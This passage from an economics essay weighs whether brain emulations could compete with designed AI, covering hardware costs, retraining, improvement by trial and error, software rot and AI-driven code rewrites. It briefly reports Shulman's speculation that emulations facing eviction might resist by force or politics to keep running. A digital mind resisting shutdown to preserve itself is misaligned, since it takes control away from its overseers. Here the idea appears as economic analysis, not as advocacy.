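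Training has the same effect. An investor can pay for one em to study a new subject and then sell the work of its copies. Shulman imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice on a Google server farm, all expert in one programming language. Then a new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who has learned the new language, offer their work for less. The Alices can't afford thousands of hours of study, so unless an investor pays for one of them to retrain, Google will evict them all.

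Designed AI could take Bob's place in Shulman's argument, which requires only that one worker earn more per unit of hardware than another. That gap could be much larger between an em and an AI than between two human programmers. Investors would retrain Alice only if they expected her to out-earn the AI by enough, and for long enough, to repay the cost of retraining.

Shulman doubted that the Alices would accept eviction without resisting, since it could mean death for them. Other ems who expected the same fate would have reason to help them resist. He concluded that owners of capital would probably lose their property unless they had reliable ways to make ems obey. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers check whether applicants have a peaceful work history. He also thought that early ems would be too quarrelsome to form strong cartels, and that cautious people could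 choose to make only copies that were sure of long, safe lives.

If Shulman is right about their power, ems might use force or politics to keep their hardware after their work stopped earning enough to pay for it. They would then have jobs because someone was covering the cost, as the machine's owner would if the clerk's em stayed on it.

### Where emulations could still cover their rent

The condition for running an em assumes that AI could use the same hardware, that AI is cheap to license, that buyers care only about the work, and that nobody restricts AI. Where one of these assumptions fails, an em could be worth running without meeting the condition.

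Some chips might be useful only to ems, which is plausible because engineers already build special chips for brain models. Suppose a machine that can run only ems costs $20 an hour over its lifetime, of which $6 is for power, cooling and space, and that the clerk's em earns $10 an hour on it. The owner of an existing machine will keep running it, because the $10 more than covers the $6. But nobody will build another, because the remaining $4 doesn't cover the $14 an hour for the machine itself.

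Korinek and Suh analyse capital that suits only one kind of task. When such capital is scarce, it can earn very high returns, but people build more of it until it earns no more than any other investment. By the same logic, owners of chips that earn too little let them wear out and build something else. The clerk's em would keep its job only as long as the existing machines lasted. The em could lose the job sooner if better AI pushed the price of a letter below 12 cents, or if an AI company offered more for the building and its power supply. Special chips would protect ems for longer only if ems running on them did more work per dollar than AI does on its own best chips.

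High licence fees for AI could also make ems competitive. In the two-job example, the em's hardware costs 40 cents per letter and the AI's costs 20 cents, so the AI's developer would have to charge more than $20 per machine-hour before the em became cheaper. With the hardware estimates for real ems, the fee would have to be nearly $40,000 an hour, and employers would hire a biological professional at $200 an hour long before it got that high.

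A developer also wouldn't want to lose customers to ems. It could keep them all by charging slightly less than an em costs, unless it had to set one price for everyone and preferred a higher price that only the richest buyers would pay. Competition makes even that higher price hard to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open models, which anyone can download.

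Some customers will want work done by a person. On Patel's podcast, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They valued a unique print more if a human had made it than if AI had. When Imas's team told buyers there would be 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, but the AI-made one didn't. Imas thinks buyers of the unique print felt a connection with the artist.

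If that result applies to services, it is a problem for ems, whose main commercial advantage is that they can be copied. A customer who pays extra for a human therapist may not pay extra for one of 500 identical ems. Biological humans could also meet the demand for human services without renting hardware. Ems would do best where customers wanted one particular person, such as a favourite singer, or where they trusted an em more than an AI and no suitable human was available.

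Limits on AI could help or hurt ems, depending on what the limits restrict. In the repost, Smith favours some limit on data centres so that AI doesn't take the land and energy people need. This would help biological workers, but it would make hardware scarcer and raise an em's rent. A limit on running AI software would lower that rent. Suppose there are 100 machines and the law lets AI use only 60. The owners of the other 40 would have to accept whatever ems could pay, even if that was only $10 an hour. They would not build more machines at that price, so ems would again depend on existing hardware, unless the law made AI's output expensive enough to raise ems' earnings.

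### Living on capital

An em whose work no longer pays can still live on its investments. Caplan made this point about biological humans on Econlib, responding to Hanson's description of robots dominating the world and ending people's ability to earn wages. He wrote that robots would dominate humans only as much as ordinary workers dominate shareholders. Hanson's growth model also allows human incomes to rise rapidly while wages collapse, provided humans keep a constant share of the world's capital.

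Ems who owned hardware would profit from the competition that put them out of work. An em with two of the $20 machines could live on one and rent the other to an AI company. If better AI pushed the rent up to $30, the em would be richer. But it would no longer be competing for work, and the machine it lived on would be something it consumed, like a house.

But most ems in Hanson's scenario could save little, because they are copies working near subsistence, often on borrowed money. As Shulman pointed out, an em's investments would earn no more than anyone else's. Those who could retire would mostly be ems who had saved before wages fell, or whose originals had been rich.

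Living slowly makes retirement much cheaper. If chip prices fell far enough for an em to cost $156 an hour at human speed, a full year would cost about $1.4 million. Covering that from a 5 per cent return would take savings of $27 million. At a thousandth of human speed, a year would cost about $1,400 and take savings of $27,000.

Slowing down saves this much only if the em frees its fast memory by spending most of its time stored on disks and returning to the chips for short bursts. Two petabytes of disk space would cost $30,000 at an assumed $15 per terabyte, or $6,000 a year if the disks lasted five years. At today's disk prices, storage would become the larger expense below about 1/200 of human speed, and slowing down further would save little.

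An em could also pause completely while its savings grew. In an economy that doubled every month, investments that kept pace would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. An em with $30,000 left after paying for its storage could wake up after that time with about $30 million.

Over longer periods, slow ems might become very rich. On Patel's podcast, Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argued that people who are never satisfied with the capital they have will save more than others and end up with most of the wealth. Retired ems could save a lot because they would spend so little, and they might come to own a large part of an economy that employed none of them. To keep that wealth, they would need the faster minds to continue respecting their property.

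## Whether emulations could be improved as designed systems can

An em that lost its job to cheaper designed AI could win it back by getting better. The usual argument that ems would instead fall further behind starts from how people would make them:

1. An em can run without anyone understanding how its brain produces thought.
2. People can't easily redesign what they don't understand.
3. Engineers can redesign AI freely, because they built it.
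4. AI therefore improves faster than ems and overtakes them.

The middle two steps of the argument are too strong. People can improve something without understanding it, and developers don't fully understand today's AI either. The conclusion still mostly holds, because developers can change the process that produced their AI and run it again, which nobody can do for a brain.

### Running a brain without understanding it

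In a 1994 essay, Hanson supposed that researchers would learn how small units of the brain behave without understanding its larger organisation. He expected such limited understanding to leave minds much as they are. He pointed out that even evolution mostly left the brain's old systems unchanged and added new ones around them.

Tom West, commenting on Caplan's Econlib post, found this almost ridiculous. West argued that anyone able to emulate a brain would know enough to keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness, especially with an unlimited supply of ems to experiment on. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be cut out while the rest went on working.

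Neural networks are a good test of West's intuition. Developers can read every number inside a language model, know the exact rule each unit follows, and can rerun the model as often as they like, but they still can't explain most of what it does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how AI models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Complete access to a system's parts evidently doesn't lead quickly to understanding the whole, so Hanson's premise looks sound for the first ems.

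The argument that opacity would make emulations hard to improve looks weaker for later emulations. Human brains don't get bigger every year as AI models have, so researchers would be studying a system of fixed size. They would also have complete records of its neural activity, which no neuroscientist has today. Emulations would probably become less opaque over time.

### Why brains resist redesign

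Programmers try to build software in modules that depend little on one another. Hanson thinks the brain is much less modular because evolution had less room to add new functions. A programmer can write a new function in an empty file, but evolution had to grow more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, delete something, or represent what was already there more compactly. Over a very long time, this produced code that is well integrated (which may be why it resists software rot) but densely tangled. Evolution also never separated memory from processing, or learning from doing, so engineers may be unable to replace what an emulation knows without changing its habits of thought.

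A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each change to one part of a system forces *m* further changes elsewhere on average, and that each of those forces *m* more. The total number of changes is then

1 / (1 − *m*)

In a modular system with *m* = 0.1, an engineer makes about 1.1 changes for every one intended. In a tangled system with *m* = 0.9, the engineer makes ten, and if *m* reaches 1, the repairs never end.

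The brain's tangled design should also hamper anyone who wants to copy its methods into designed AI. Hanson compares the task to learning to program by inspecting another programmer's object code, the machine instructions a compiler produces, without the original names and comments. If he is right, owners can't redesign their ems, but AI developers can't copy the ems' best methods either. This protects ems from competition only if AI needs those methods. Language models have come a long way by learning from text instead, so the brain's opacity would still prevent owners from redesigning ems while giving ems little protection.

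Peter McCluskey, reviewing *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor, considers Hanson's assumptions about opacity the most uncertain in the book. Hanson assumes that human-level intelligence requires complex systems and is therefore hard to understand. He concludes that ems will live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds human-level AI from scratch, and that it will be quite a while before anyone re-engineers ems into something very different. But developers have already made great progress towards human-level AI without first understanding intelligence, and somebody might re-engineer ems without first understanding them.

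McCluskey gives the example of an emulated bonobo, an ape closely related to the chimpanzee. If tweaking its intelligence produced something cleverer than any human, Hanson would have been only slightly wrong about how far brains can change. But the world would look very different from his scenario, and McCluskey thinks it would be harder to analyse.

The example isn't absurd. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a bonobo's and is organized in much the same way, so evolution has already turned an ape's brain into a far more capable one without anyone understanding how it worked. But that took millions of years, and an enhanced bonobo would start without language or a profession. Somebody would have to raise and teach it, so its owner would lose the advantage of copying a worker who is already skilled.

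### Improving ems by trial and error

Employers could get better ems without any brain science by choosing better people to scan. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Selection brings large gains at first, but they shrink as the search widens and end once the best people have been scanned. If ability at a job follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 8 billion is about 6.4, so searching the entire world only doubles the gain from searching a large company.

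Further gains would have to come from tweaks. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander compares them to changing the background colour of a web page, which people can usually do by experimenting with the code even if they can't read it. By McCluskey's account, Hanson allows that tweaks could at most double an em's IQ before returns diminish. Taken literally, doubling is a large gain, since fewer than one person in 70 billion would score 200, twice the average, on the usual scale. But IQ scores compare people with one another, so it is hard to say what doubling would mean for an em whose original already scored 150, or how much more such an em would produce. Hanson argues that gains of this size would make little difference to his scenario. McCluskey finds his reasons somewhat plausible but expects them to convince few sceptics.

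Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes two ways an employer could take trial and error further. The employer could save an emulation at regular intervals, find the moment when it worked best, and start every short task with a copy from that moment. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

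Engineers could alter a copied em's software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise its output. Some of these improvements would depend on one em's peculiarities, while others would also work on unrelated ems. This approach requires ems that accept being deleted. Shulman thinks competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

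Starting each task from a copy saved at its best moment gives emulations no lead over AI, because a language model can also start every task fresh. Repeatedly selecting the best copies and varying them is more promising because the gains accumulate. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon grants that the brain looks like spaghetti code but adds that "if evolution can try variations, so can we".

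How fast this would go depends on how long each test takes. An alteration that damages learning might not show for months. If testers therefore watched every altered copy for a subjective year, and each generation were 5 per cent more productive than the last, productivity would double in about 14 generations. That would take nearly three years at five times human speed, which is roughly the limit with present connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At Hanson's 1,000 times human speed, however, 14 generations would take five days, and ems could keep pace with designed AI for as long as testers kept finding improvements.

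The cost of testing changes to an em rises and falls with the cost of running one. At the estimated $8,000 per subjective hour for an em running at five times human speed, running 1,000 altered copies for a subjective year would cost $70 billion. At $10 per subjective hour, it would cost $88 million. Trial and error is therefore a poor way to make ems competitive in the first place, though it might work well once they were cheap.

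By then the incentive to improve ems would be strong. A commenter on Hanson's post *Alexander on Age of Em* pointed out that an em that does the same work with 10 per cent less processing power could take over its whole industry. If the new ems paid 5 per cent of their wages to the researchers who improved them, the researchers would receive $5 billion a year from an industry with annual wages of $100 billion. Shulman is less sure that researchers could collect the money. Pirates would have a strong reason to steal the improved em, and if it copied itself freely, wages would soon fall until there was little left to share.

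Savings of this size matter in competition between ems, but they do little to help ems compete with AI. At the low end of the estimate, an em would need 1,250 times as much hardware as a copy of a leading AI model. Researchers would have to cut that hardware by 10 per cent 68 times in a row to close the gap, even if AI did not improve.

### Distilling an em into a smaller network

A bigger saving might come from distillation. AI developers already make cheaper models this way, by running a large model on many inputs, recording what it does, and training a smaller one to do the same. An em could serve as the large model, and the smaller model might run on a few chips instead of thousands.

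How well this works depends on the data available to train the smaller network. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, engineers could record the signals entering and leaving each region and train a small network to replace it. These recordings would provide an enormous amount of training data. If the regions are too tangled for that, engineers would have only the em's outward behaviour, which provides much less data. Suppose a person speaks and writes 16,000 words a day, each carrying about 10 bits of information. That comes to 7 megabytes a year, while storing an em's synapses takes about 2 petabytes, some 270 million times as much. Most of that detail may not affect behaviour, but nobody knows which part does. The diary in the example from Zanichelli and colleagues also holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

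Engineers could probably train a network to imitate an em's behaviour over a few seconds by putting the em into millions of brief situations and recording its responses. Behaviour over years is much harder to imitate because an em learns from everything it does, whereas a language model doesn't change while a smaller one learns to imitate it. A faithful imitation would have to respond as the em does today and also change as the em would after a bereavement or ten years in a job. A thousand copies of the em running at five times human speed could supply a thousand separate years of examples in 73 days, but none of them would show how someone changes over a decade. Copies would have to live through the whole decade to show that, which would take two calendar years at the same speed, and each copy would be a person spending ten years of their life producing training data.

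Distillation makes ems cheaper by discarding much of what distinguishes them from designed AI. An employer might not care, since a distilled accountant that did the accounts well would be useful even if it never changed. But a company that wants only the skill can train a model on the work of living accountants, without paying to scan anyone's brain.

### How freely developers can change AI

The claim that engineers can redesign AI freely fits hand-written programs, in which somebody chose every line, but not language models. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

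Researchers have made some progress in understanding what happens inside neural networks. About ten years ago, they examined individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. By mid-2024 they could use sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's mixed internal activity into simpler patterns, on models with billions of parameters. They can also make limited changes to models. In knowledge editing, they find where a model stores a piece of information and alter it. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the model's activity while it runs, which pushes its behaviour in one direction, as a drug might. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether such methods can deal with the most serious failures, and they warn that partial understanding could create false confidence.

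Developers can't redesign a language model as a mechanic would redesign an engine, but they can change the architecture, the data or the objective, retrain from random numbers and keep whatever scores better. Training a large model from scratch takes weeks or months, while a lighter adjustment to an existing model can take days. Much of this is trial and error too, but the trials take relatively little computing. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a better training method, it gave each one 3,000 processor hours for all its experiments, whereas running one em for one hour would take about 20,000 processor hours.

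Researchers can't retrain an emulation with a few settings changed, because evolution and a particular upbringing made its brain, and they can't repeat either. They can teach it, but it would keep the same architecture and much the same habits.

AI developers can also combine what a model learns in different jobs by adding records of all those jobs to the next version's training data. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that there may be no way to merge em copies that have adapted to different tasks into one mind with all their skills. A company that made every worker from one central em would therefore innovate less, and the em that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson was arguing against Shulman's superorganisms, but his point is also a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than ems.

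Ems would benefit from some of the same tools as designed AI. Steering should work on simulated neurons, and a sufficiently advanced AI might understand the brain well enough to redesign it. But that AI's owner would have to prefer improving ems to improving the AI.

### Whether competition would leave anything human

Alexander worries that trial and error would work too well. Psychiatric drugs can already suppress sexual desire or keep attention on a task. An em has no body to suffer side effects, so engineers could apply a simulated stimulant to a single brain region, test it on thousands of copies and reload any that went wrong. They could also give an employer control of the em's reward centre. The em's owner would raise the dose if its attention drifted from work, for example from drafting a contract to thinking about philosophy.

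Alexander places this on a spectrum that ends in what the philosopher Nick Land calls the Ascended Economy. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines, until it produces nothing that any person wants, only batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to similar companies. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one full of thoroughly tweaked ems.

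Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how useful human habits are. Each part of the mind evolved because it helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose the parts than to throw them out. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who also look after their working relationships, and love and sex can help with those. Hanson's example of a productive worker was Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make Alexander more productive overall. But he offered no assurances about the long term.

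His book predicts that ems will probably weaken some inclinations, such as those for art, sex and parenting, but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He expects features to last longest if they support social life, serve as shared standards, or are shared by humans and most other mammals.

Caplan thought employers might not need to edit anyone. He argued on Econlib that if they can pick a tiny group from all of humanity, they will pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. But such people may not be the most productive, as Hanson's point about daydreaming and office friendships suggests.

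Hanson is probably right about the first ems, because crude tweaks to a tangled system usually do damage. But much of his defence depends on ems working with humans or copies of humans, among whom friendship and office politics are useful. If most of their colleagues were designed AI, ems' social instincts would help them less, and their owners would have more reason to suppress those instincts. Ems competing with AI would also be in a market where a small gain in output decides who can afford hardware. Shulman argues that this kind of competition could force ems to adopt alterations that risk insanity or changed values.

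### When an altered em becomes a new AI

Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start to edit them, and at some point the result is no longer an emulation. Measurements can't determine where that point is. Testers can check a new emulation against recordings of the original brain, but after a deliberate alteration the two should differ, so a mismatch no longer shows that anything is wrong.

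A person who takes a stimulant is still the same person, and an em given a simulated dose is still the same em. A network trained only on an em's finished work contains none of the original circuits, so it is designed AI. An em with one enlarged brain region, or with its visual system replaced by a small trained network, is somewhere in between.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. They might replace the brain gradually, or upload it and then enhance the upload. Chalmers expects either route to produce an enhanced nonbiological system. That description would fit a heavily altered emulation, but it leaves open how much of the person would remain.

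Hanson's writings differ on whether substantially reorganising emulations would end their era or prolong it. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would be over once people could modify minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds. In his later essay on brain code, he suggests that the descendants of brain code may become better organised by the time designed AI catches up, and he counts this as a reason to expect brain code to have a long future.

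For the economic question, a useful test is whether the brain scan still contributes anything. Suppose a company discards everything that came from the scan and trains a replacement on other data. If the replacement does the job as well at the same cost, the old worker was in effect designed AI, even though it began as a scan. If customers notice that the singer no longer remembers them, or that the lawyer's judgement has gone, the scan was still contributing. An emulation with modest tweaks clearly still depends on its scan, but such tweaks can't close a cost gap of a thousandfold or more. Changes large enough to close it would probably have to discard most of what came from the scan.

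## The comparison with old software that stays in use

An emulation (em) that costs more than designed AI could still keep its job if replacing it were too much trouble. Large old programs stay in use for this reason. Many banks still keep their accounts with programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Better languages have existed for decades, but a bank that switches has to pay for a new program and may break something that works. If ems arrived before designed AI could do their jobs, and firms and markets formed around them, they might last for the same reason.

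Hanson applies the comparison more to whole frameworks than to single programs. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. She should hope that Microsoft's operating systems stay dominant, because other companies' frameworks would bring in other people's designs. Hanson treats human minds, and everything people have adapted to them, as a framework too, with ordinary software as its rival. If ems come first, he expects people to keep adapting trade, politics and war to humanlike minds for more doublings of the economy, and he expects later software to inherit more from the brain.

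### Why Hanson expects brains to age better than programs

People replace ordinary software all the time, so the comparison helps the case for ems only if brains are unusually durable. Hanson argues that they are in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*. As programmers adapt a program to new uses, it becomes more fragile and harder to change, which he calls rot. Programmers have therefore written most of today's programs from scratch, often more than once, rather than editing the first program that did the same job.

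Programmers slow rot with modular designs and with abstraction. Abstraction replaces several similar parts with one general part, so programmers need to make each improvement only once. Good abstractions take a long time to find, and the search is hardly worth it for a program that will soon rot. Hanson thinks programmers therefore tend to write new code that is very modular but not very well organised.

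Evolution had too little room in the brain to work that way, so over a very long time it found better abstractions. Hanson thinks this explains why brains are less modular than programs but better integrated, and why the old systems people learn with show little sign of rot.

What a person learns in one lifetime does seem to rot, which is why Hanson limits an em's career to about a subjective century. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects ems to be erased once they are too inflexible to earn their subsistence. An employer could then start again with a copy saved when the em was younger, so the saved scan would outlast any individual worker.

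Hanson also suggests a way to test his account. Evolution wrote the brain, brains write programs, and some programs write further code, which he calls "code-cubed". Since programs are less well integrated than brains, the code they write should be even more modular, worse organised and quicker to rot than code written by people. Hanson hadn't found data on this, but a commenter on the essay gave the example of tools that generate code from the layout of a database. Programmers hardly ever edit this code and instead regenerate it whenever the layout changes.

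From this, Hanson predicts which jobs each kind of code will get. Artificial code should get small, simple tasks, because running an entire brain for them is wasteful, and tasks that keep changing, because they will soon need new code anyway. Brains should get tasks that are broad, stable and closely connected to many other tasks. In most organisations, work near the bottom is narrow and changes quickly, while work near the top involves broader considerations that change more slowly. He therefore expects that "brains will manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details". Brains would also be harder to displace from these connected tasks once they held many of them.

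### Whether software has to rot

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed the claim about rot in his 2015 post *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux for one kind of personal computer. By 2015 Linux had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, ran much of the internet and was the basis of Android phones. Linux and the Apache web server, whose name is a pun on "a patched server", both became more flexible with age. Lemire credits modularity and abstraction, among other techniques. For example, if a phone has no sound, a programmer can look at a sound driver of a few thousand lines and ignore the other millions. Lemire thinks programmers often start from scratch because writing code is more fun than reading it.

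Hanson replied almost a year later in *Why Does Software Rot?*, which separates architecture from content. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. On this view, Linux and Apache grew so large because their architecture suited a stable problem and nobody had to change it. Lemire had conceded that Oracle's database was not designed to run on thousands of cloud servers and that some companies were replacing it. Hanson took this as an example of an architecture that no longer fitted.

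The distinction is sensible, but it makes rot hard to test, because architecture is by definition the part that is hard to change. Lemire proposed a better test. If updates damage software, then heavily developed programs such as Linux should age faster than programs that people rarely touch. Lemire expected the opposite, but neither he nor Hanson produced measurements. Hanson still held his view in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast conversation with Damien Filiatrault, where he said that systems rot and that people usually end up throwing them away.

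Lemire and Hanson also disagree about how modular the brain is. Lemire considers it modular, since a stroke can blind someone without stopping them from walking. A correspondent on the Extropians' mailing list made a similar point to Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*: a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass large parts of the motor system and move a limb. Hanson answered that one such result doesn't show that brains are any more modular than typical software. That is a fair reply, but it weakens his own contrast, which depends on brains being clearly less modular than software.

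Hanson's reply to Lemire has both favorable and unfavorable implications for ems. The human mind's architecture suits a very old problem, dealing with other people. While an em's colleagues and customers are humans or other ems, it can keep adding content. If most are eventually AIs that think and communicate differently, the problem will have changed, and on Hanson's account a system as large and old as the brain can't easily change its architecture to match.

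### Why old programs survive, and whether an em would

Engineers who work on old systems give several reasons for keeping them. Osmani (2026) points out in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that the code of an old system no longer fully describes what the system does, because some of the rules exist only in people's heads or in the expectations of other teams. Babushka (2026) adds in *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business* that an odd-looking line often fixes a failure everyone has forgotten, so a company that throws the code away will run into the same bugs again.

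Stored data and outside connections make replacement harder still. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes moving a blogging program of about 40,000 lines to a new framework. Existing settings, news feeds, web addresses and passwords all had to keep working. The old program also usually gains features while developers build its replacement, and the replacement then needs them too. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this is how a nine-month estimate turns into eighteen months or more.

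An em has some of these protections but not others.

| What protects an old program | Whether an em has it |
|---|---|
| Stored data | Partly: it remembers clients and cases, but most records are in the firm's files |
| Connections to other systems | Hardly: it reads, writes and talks, and so does a language model |
| Unwritten rules | Yes, although it can explain some of them |
| Risk of failure during the switch | Less, because an employer can move one task at a time |
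| Low running costs | No |

An em's best protection against replacement is probably its knowledge of unwritten rules. An emulated lawyer knows which judge dislikes long filings and which client always pays late. But unlike a COBOL program, she can answer questions, and her employer could pay one copy of her to spend a month writing down what she knows. She might refuse, and people can't put all of their skill into words, so she would keep some of this protection.

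Her employer can also replace her without rewriting her mind, as long as it gets the work done some other way. A bank that retires a COBOL program, by contrast, has to reproduce nearly everything the program does. In 1988, Cherniak argued in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* that a complete program for the human mind would be so large, interconnected and patched together that nobody could verify it. He asked whether anyone could rationally rely on such a program as much as on a human taxi driver. Companies now run driverless taxis for paying passengers in several cities, and they didn't have to write a program for a taxi driver's mind to do it.

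An employer could give AI the lawyer's invoices first, then her routine letters, and leave the negotiations until last. This works less well when tasks depend on each other. If she learns from late payments that a client is in trouble, she will negotiate worse once she stops handling invoices. This gives some support to Hanson's argument, but an employer can get around the problem by having the AI report late payments to her. Each task she loses also leaves less work to pay for her hardware.

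Running costs are the biggest difference between ems and old software. Babushka worked on two systems, each about ten years old or more, and thinks their owners were right never to reinvest in them. The companies had paid for the code long ago, so each further year of service was almost free. An em never becomes almost free, because it occupies hardware that could be doing something else. After eight halvings of chip prices, an em might cost $156 an hour and an AI at most 13 cents. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the em would cost $312,000 and the AI at most $260. A firm with 1,000 copies of the same em would save over $300 million a year by switching, and because the copies are the same, it would need to work out how to replace them only once.

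Much cheaper ems would not change this conclusion. If an em cost $1 an hour and AI remained more than a thousand times cheaper, the same firm would still save about $2 million a year. Copied workers are also particularly tempting to replace, because a replacement that works for one copy works for all of them.

### The rewrites of 2026

The comparison with old software also assumes that replacement is expensive, and for software it has become much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and rewrote the 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Some copies wrote code, while others saw only the changes and looked for reasons they were wrong.

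The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the AI did the work for between a fifth and a quarter of the money and in less than a thirtieth of the time. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in an installed copy. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, says "barely anyone noticed" the change.

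GitHub similarly used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. It took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineer's Codex (2026) says in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that the work took around $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of Toub's time, where a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, much as an employer might replace an em one task at a time.

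Both projects had source code and tests, which a brain lacks. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks, and they didn't depend on Zig, the language Sumner was leaving. Even so, most of the 19 faults came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. Engineer's Codex notes that an old program serves as a specification for the new one, but that AI agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. An em would have far more hidden behaviour than Bun.

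The Bun rewrite was also a port. Sumner deliberately kept the architecture and made the Rust look like translated Zig, to be tidied later. In Hanson's terms, this is closer to emulating a brain than to replacing one with designed AI. The rewrite shows that AI can port an old system cheaply, but it is weaker evidence that AI can replace an architecture that no longer fits.

Although a brain comes without tests, an em could supply them. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool for Claude Code that extracts rules from old code, runs the old and new versions on identical inputs and plants deliberate errors to see whether the tests catch them. An employer could similarly give the same case to an AI and to a fresh copy of an em and compare the answers. Unlike a biological worker, a fresh copy wouldn't get tired or remember the earlier cases. If each answer took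 one minute, matching Bun's 1.4 million checks would take about 23,000 hours of em time, which would cost over $900 million at $40,000 an hour but $3.6 million at $156. Testing a replacement would therefore become affordable at about the time ems became cheap enough to employ widely.

Cheap rewriting also makes durability less valuable. If a new program costs $165,000 and takes 11 days, a company loses little by choosing one that will rot in five years. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked whether complex systems might have shorter lives in a world dominated by AI. AI-written code may well rot faster, as Hanson's account of code-cubed predicts. Osmani warns that unsupervised agents in an old codebase can produce code that works but has the wrong design and brittle tests. But people can tolerate rot if starting again is cheap, just as programmers regenerate database code without worrying about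 how it ages.

### Whether brains are still the most general code

Hanson's predictions also depend on brains being more general than software. He wrote that brains were far more powerful and general than anything people knew how to build with artificial code, however much hardware or labour they used. This was reasonable when the alternative was hand-written software, but it is no longer true. Claude planned, wrote, reviewed and debugged the new version of Bun, and the same model can draft a contract or translate a letter. People are still better at some things, such as inventing new training methods, but AI in late 2026 is clearly general enough to compete for broad tasks.

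Hanson's essay briefly mentions that statistical analysis of large datasets generates a few parts of artificial code. Language models are made this way, and his theory suggests why they turned out to be so general. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and training has to fit everything the model learns into them. Evolution faced a similar shortage of room in the brain. If such a shortage produces good abstractions, trained networks should also be well integrated, hard to take apart and good at broad tasks, which is largely what developers have found. The brain may still have better abstractions after its much longer history, but it is no longer the only code that had to develop with limited room.

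Hanson came close to considering this possibility in 2017, when he polled his Twitter followers about software in the distant future. Only a quarter expected humanlike software to lose badly to familiar kinds. Most of those who expected it to lose thought that entirely new categories of software would appear. Hanson was unconvinced, partly because a new category starts with less investment and with nothing else adapted to it. Language models are arguably such a category. They overcame both disadvantages by learning from human writing, which also lets them fit into offices built for people.

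Hanson's prediction about who manages whom has fared better so far. Sumner decided that Bun should move to Rust, chose to do it all at once, and spent about three hours with Claude settling how to translate one language into the other. When copies of Claude started running commands that interfered with one another's work, he had the instructions changed for all of them. Toub directed most of GitHub's project. In both cases a person made the main decisions and AI did the detailed work, which included translating 1,448 files. If AI can take over that much of a project, it may soon be able to manage one too, so this division of labour is weak evidence that brains will keep the top jobs.

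### How long incumbency could last

Even if nobody replaced an em, ems could lose most of their share of income as the economy grew. Suppose that every em keeps its present work but all new work goes to AI. If the economy doubles every month, the ems' share of income halves every month. It falls from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent in the fourth month, and to about 0.1 per cent after ten. Old COBOL programs are in a similar position, since they still run but programmers write most new software in other languages. Ems that survived like this would cover their costs, but they would not have the large share of world income that Hanson has in mind.

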